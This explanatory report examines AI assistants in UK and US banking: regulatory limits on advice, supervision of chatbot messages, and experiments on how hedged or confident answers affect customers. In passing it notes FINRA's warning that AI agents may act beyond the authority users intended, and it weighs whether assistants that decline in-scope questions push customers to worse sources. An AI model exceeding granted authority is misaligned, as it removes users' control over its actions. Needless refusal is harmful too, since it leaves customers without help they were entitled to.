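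Starling says it tests its AI features on large datasets before release, but it gives no accuracy rate for the assistant. It warns customers that answers may not be complete and lets them contact staff at any hour. Frederic Laurent, the bank's deputy chief information officer, told TechRadar in August 2026 that adoption could still be stronger, and that older customers and those new to the bank had embraced the assistant most. New customers may be less likely to notice a mistake about the bank's own products.

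### Revolut's ban on advice

Revolut, another app-based financial firm, bans its assistant from giving financial or investment advice. The assistant can state facts about a customer's investments, explain financial products and offer budgeting tips, but it cannot place, change or cancel an investment order. If it cannot answer, or if Revolut thinks the customer needs more help, it passes the conversation to a staff member.

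The order restriction prevents a specific kind of harm, whatever the model writes. The ban on advice gives less protection, because part of it is an instruction to customers not to ask for advice or rely on the assistant for recommendations. That instruction does not show how the model replies to "Should I sell my shares?" The model could accurately list the customer's recent losses and still push the customer towards selling. Revolut also states that the assistant does not assess a customer's situation beyond their activity in the app, so it may have no information about a debt elsewhere.

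### What targeted support allows

The rules in the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) let UK firms offer targeted support, in which they make suggestions on pensions and investments to groups of similar customers. Freshfields' *FCA unveils near-final rules for targeted support in pensions and retail investments* (2026) describes these suggestions as ready-made, whereas regulated advice must reflect the individual customer's circumstances.

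A firm might define a group as people with more than £20,000 in cash, no expensive debts and no need for the money within five years. It could suggest that they consider investing part of the cash. An adviser would also ask about the customer's other investments, their family and how they would react to a loss.

This arrangement would suit a restricted assistant. The assistant could use a language model to ask the qualifying questions and a fixed set of rules to determine whether the customer belongs to the group, then show a suggestion that staff had approved. The model might still misread "I've got a loan, but it's nearly paid off" as no debt, so before making the suggestion, the assistant should show the customer the facts it used.

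Targeted support reduces the problem of true answers that do not fit the customer, but only for the characteristics that the firm asks about. It does not cover mortgages or debt, where the same line between guidance and advice causes difficulty. Mills suggests reconsidering the limits if AI later makes fewer errors, so that firms can give more individual help.

The FCA is also helping firms test such systems with real customers through a scheme called AI Live Testing. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA says the firms' projects included support with debt and financial advice. The FCA (2026) selected eight more firms for the second group, including Barclays and UBS. One of the uses this group is testing is AI-enabled targeted support for investments.

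The FCA does not appear to have published findings from either group. It planned a report on good and poor practice for late 2026 and an evaluation for the first quarter of 2027. Those reports would be much more useful if they gave error rates and the share of questions each assistant declined.

### Reviewing a broker's messages in the United States

US brokers have to consider whether they can supervise what an assistant sends. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees them, states that FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The report suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people review outputs. It also warns that AI agents may act beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and suggests limiting what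 the agents can do.

Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. A written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor normally has to approve before use. A supervisor can approve a stock reply once, but a newly generated reply goes to one customer and looks more like correspondence, which a firm can often review after sending it.

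Reviewing a sample of replies after they are sent is a good way to estimate an error rate, but it catches few of the errors. If an assistant sends 100,000 replies a month, 2% of them wrong, and staff read a random 1%, they will see about 20 of the 2,000 wrong replies. By then, the customers who received those 20 may already have acted on them. Brokers therefore have a practical reason to prefer approved replies, at least on subjects where a mistake is expensive.

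FINRA found that its member firms mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, and that their early projects focus on internal efficiency.

### Where customers go with unanswered questions

The main argument against tight limits is that a customer who gets no answer from a bank can easily ask a general chatbot. Only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, while about 26% trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. Only about two in five people correctly identify their level of protection when using these tools. A bank's refusal could therefore send a customer to a service that is no more accurate and offers no access to the ombudsman.

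There is some evidence of harm from this. Debt advisers told the Mills Review that they had to steer clients back to a safer course after general AI tools gave them incorrect information. This can be difficult because false information can keep influencing people after it has been corrected. Regulated firms also complained to the review that they cannot offer the personal support that unregulated AI companies can.

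These figures do not show how often a refusal sends someone to a chatbot, because people who trust ChatGPT might have asked it first anyway. We also cannot assume that the other 91% of consumers want an adviser but cannot afford one, although the FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people.

Supporters of tight limits can reply that customers have more reason to trust a bank's assistant than a general chatbot, so they may be more likely to act on its mistakes. A restricted assistant can also pass a question to staff, which a general chatbot cannot do. Help could also come from outside the banks. Mills recommends developing a public-interest AI service to support people's financial decisions, which could help those without an adviser.

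Whether restricting an assistant helps customers depends on what they do after it declines to answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 customers each ask a question outside its scope. If the assistant answered them all and got 10% wrong, it would give 100 wrong answers. If it declined them all, 400 customers might reach staff, who get 5% wrong, and 300 might ask a general chatbot, which gets 20% wrong. That would produce 80 wrong answers, 20 fewer than before, but the other 300 customers would give up without an answer. The 60 customers misled by the chatbot would also have little chance of redress. If 400 customers used the chatbot instead of 300, the total would be 100 wrong answers, the same as without the restriction.

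A bank could measure this by randomly giving customers a narrower or a broader version of its assistant. It would mark a sample of the answers, then ask customers whose questions went unanswered where they went for an answer and what they learned. Most importantly, it would compare how many customers in each group later paid avoidable charges, missed deadlines or bought unsuitable products. Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these outcomes. In the FCA's savings experiment, people who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future, even though their groups did worse on average at choosing an account.

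## How customers respond to confident and to hedged answers

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" protects customers only if it changes what they do, such as by leading them to check the answer or ask a member of staff. The best experiments on this use medical and general-knowledge questions. Experiments on financial advice have tested how closely people follow it and whether they notice bad advice, but they do not seem to have varied how confident the advice sounds while keeping everything else the same.

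### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer unaided. Participants could use any source. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot with links to sources, and four of the eight were wrong.

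One of the AI groups saw only answers without hedges. In another group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the last group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
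| Participant's answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Desire to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it by less, and that gain could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, but only because this AI was wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Participants were therefore reacting to the wording alone. A well-trained assistant would hedge mostly when it was likely to be wrong, so its hedges could help more than the ones in the study did.

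There was no sign in this study that hedging some answers made the others seem safer. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the group that saw first-person hedges still got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful in general.

The first-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system. That is a drawback for firms, although few would release an assistant that hedged half its answers.

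### What readers infer from an explanation

Most answers contain no hedge, so readers have to judge from the explanation how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 US participants do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

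Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' usual explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than the others.

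The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in an answer more than "I am somewhat sure" did. Longer explanations raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A bank's assistant that explains a pension rule in three paragraphs may therefore be more convincing than one that uses a single sentence, even if both state the rule incorrectly.

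Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence happened to match. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had little knowledge of their own to draw on. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

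This probably explains much of the difference from the medical experiment, in which participants could look things up. Those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A customer who doubts a fee also needs somewhere to check it.

### Experiments with financial advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much AI advice changes a pension portfolio. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI and could revise their choices.

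About 81% of people changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically making about half the suggested adjustment. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation had put 50 percentage points more into shares than the other, the final portfolios would have differed by about 18 points.

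Participants gave the advice substantial weight, and also showing half of them a short rationale made no detectable difference. A bank therefore cannot assume that adding reasons will make customers more careful.

People also struggle to recognise good advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an assistant that tailored its advice to the investor, but they could not tell it apart from one that gave untailored advice. They also had more emotional trust in an extroverted assistant, although it gave worse advice.

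*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) gave 285 US adults recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, an expert or an online community. The facts and the direction of the advice stayed the same, but tone and reasoning format changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of confidence.

### The FCA's savings experiment

In the FCA experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, which had 9,305 UK participants, people did worse with a restricted chatbot than with a help page. Participants played a saver who could put away £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate. A regular saver account was the right choice among the four types of account.

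| | Help page | Page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Comprehension questions right | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Opened the chatbot | – | 58% | 74% |
| Follow-up questions opened, of three | – | 25% | 20% |

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. If they had guessed among the four accounts and the rest of the group had done as well as the people with the page, about 43% of the group would have chosen correctly. Low use therefore explains only about half of the 12-point fall. Even the people in this group who opened at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time.

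Comprehension differed little between the groups. The chatbot-only group did worse on a question about tax on savings interest (69% against 75%) but about as well as the others on compound interest. A firm that tested only whether customers understood its assistant would therefore have missed most of the harm.

The researchers had checked the chatbot's prewritten replies for accuracy and relevance, adjusted the prompts where necessary and selected the best replies. Hallucination is therefore unlikely to have caused the poor choices. The human-written page and the chatbot differed in both wording and layout, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

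In a separate FCA test of simplified financial definitions, two members of staff marked each definition, and a program measured how readable it was and how closely it matched a reference definition. The two sets of results agreed poorly. Staff gave high marks to 21 definitions that were harder to read than the originals, perhaps because they valued precision. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that neither method can fully replace testing with consumers.

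### What consumers report doing

In April 2026, the FCA and Yonder ran an online survey asking 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts how they use AI advice. The widely quoted 16% who use AI for personal finance are 16% of the 92% of respondents who do at least one task such as budgeting or reviewing investments.

Of these users, 72% had AI summarise, explain or simplify information. About 24% uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements, and 14% gave AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

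Most people who used AI to choose a financial product reported comparing its advice with other sources, from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. Between 14% and 25% followed the AI's suggestion, depending on the product.

People may check answers less often than they report. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources.

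Only 27% of people who had used AI trusted it to admit when it does not know. But about a fifth of all consumers were regular users who trusted AI to do this or to avoid misleading them. Of this group, 63% considered AI a reliable source of financial information, compared with 27% of other regular users. The more trusting users are probably the most exposed to confident errors, because they may assume that an answer without a hedge is right.

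Low trust does not always stop people from using AI. Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise in managing money. About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI for it.

### The survey in which 19% lost money

The most quoted figure on harm comes from a 2025 Pearl.com survey of 2,000 US adults, in which 19% reported losing more than $100 by following financial advice from AI. Kessel (2025) presents this as a share of people who took such advice in the headline, *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, but as a share of Americans in general in the text, so it is unclear which group the 19% refers to.

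According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), 20% of people had acted on financial advice from AI. If the 19% who lost money are a share of everyone, then about 95% of those who acted on the advice lost money, which is hard to believe. If they are a share of those who acted, then about 4% of everyone lost money.

Other surveys found much better outcomes. Among Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, NerdWallet found that 39% said it had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. In a Wells Fargo survey described in EMARKETER's *Gen Z looks to AI and social media for financial ideas*, 90% of those who acted on AI suggestions called them profitable or worthwhile. In a survey of younger adults who had used AI for financial advice, reported by Fortune (2025), 80% said it had helped, but more than half had made a bad decision.

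Self-reported losses are weak evidence. Pearl.com let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and did not ask how they had lost the money. A respondent could report a loss after buying a sensible fund just before the market fell, but might never learn of a missed tax credit. Live Science gives the example of an AI-suggested retirement account conversion that would raise a woman's Medicare premiums two years later, which she would be unlikely to mention in a survey now.

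A survey also cannot show what people would have done without AI. The lifetime simulation in *AI Financial Advice*, which WNYC describes, handles this better because it compared following the advice with what would have happened otherwise.

Pearl.com also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI answers that human experts verify, according to *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025), its press release about an earlier survey. With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, but a large sample does not correct for an ambiguous question or biased recruitment.

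### When hedging does harm

Many people ignore hedges. In the medical experiment, participants still agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. When the hedged answers were wrong, participants answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. The table shows how often participants were right after a plain answer and after a hedged one.

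| Type of hedge | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Let $w$ be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. On these figures, a first-person hedge changes people's accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$8.4w - 3.0(1-w)$$

This is positive only when $w$ is above about 26% for first-person hedges and about 43% for impersonal ones. An assistant that was wrong 10% of the time and hedged at random would lower people's accuracy on the hedged questions by about two percentage points with first-person hedges and nine with impersonal ones.

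These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. They also weight all mistakes equally. If acting on a false answer harms a customer far more than rejecting a true one, hedging is worthwhile at a lower $w$. But the calculation shows why an assistant that is usually right should not hedge every answer.

A more serious objection is that hedging lets a firm blame the customer. A few participants in the medical experiment suspected this, including one who thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility". Most of those who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly.

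Asking customers to check an answer is reasonable when they can do so easily, such as by opening a linked fee schedule, but less so when the bank could look up the fee itself. A bank can test whether its hedges are informative by comparing error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, since equal rates would mean the hedges mainly protect the bank.

Customers may also not realise how much risk they are taking. In the FCA's survey, 41% of people who used AI for personal finance wrongly believed they had a formal route to complain about investment advice from a general chatbot, compared with 21% of all consumers.

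### Which wording works best

An assistant can express doubt in at least four ways, shown here with an invented pension charge.

| Form | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Number | "I'm 60% confident that your plan charges £150." |
| Words | "I'm not sure, but I think your plan charges £150." |
| Reason for doubt | "I found two versions of your plan's terms, and only one mentions the £150 charge." |
| Next step | "Check the charges page in your plan's terms before you withdraw." |

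The best direct evidence is on confidence expressed in words, especially in the first person. The exact phrase matters. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These results are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. A firm that wants customers to check an answer should therefore use a phrase that clearly expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure", rather than one like "I'm pretty sure".

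Numbers are more precise than verbal hedges, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance. They also note that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty. More detailed displays may not help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations within an answer and for the whole answer. None significantly changed participants' confidence in the model's answers compared with no display.

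The evidence for giving **reasons** is weaker. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident even when the explanations began with a hedge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations between users and language models, cites earlier experiments suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly. A short reason for doubt might work better than a long explanation of the answer, but these experiments did not compare the two.

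The most useful addition to a hedge is probably a next step, such as an instruction to check the answer. Doubt improved people's answers when they could look things up, but not when they had to rely on their own knowledge. This is an inference from two different experiments, neither of which tested such an instruction.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, gives examples of first-person hedges in words and numbers. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

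A bank could adapt the design of *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), which randomly showed some participants a model's answer alone and others the answer with its stated confidence. The bank could add one version with a verbal hedge and another with a next step, and use questions with known answers about its own products. It should record whether customers open the relevant terms and which product they choose, because the FCA's participants understood the guidance well and still often chose the wrong account.
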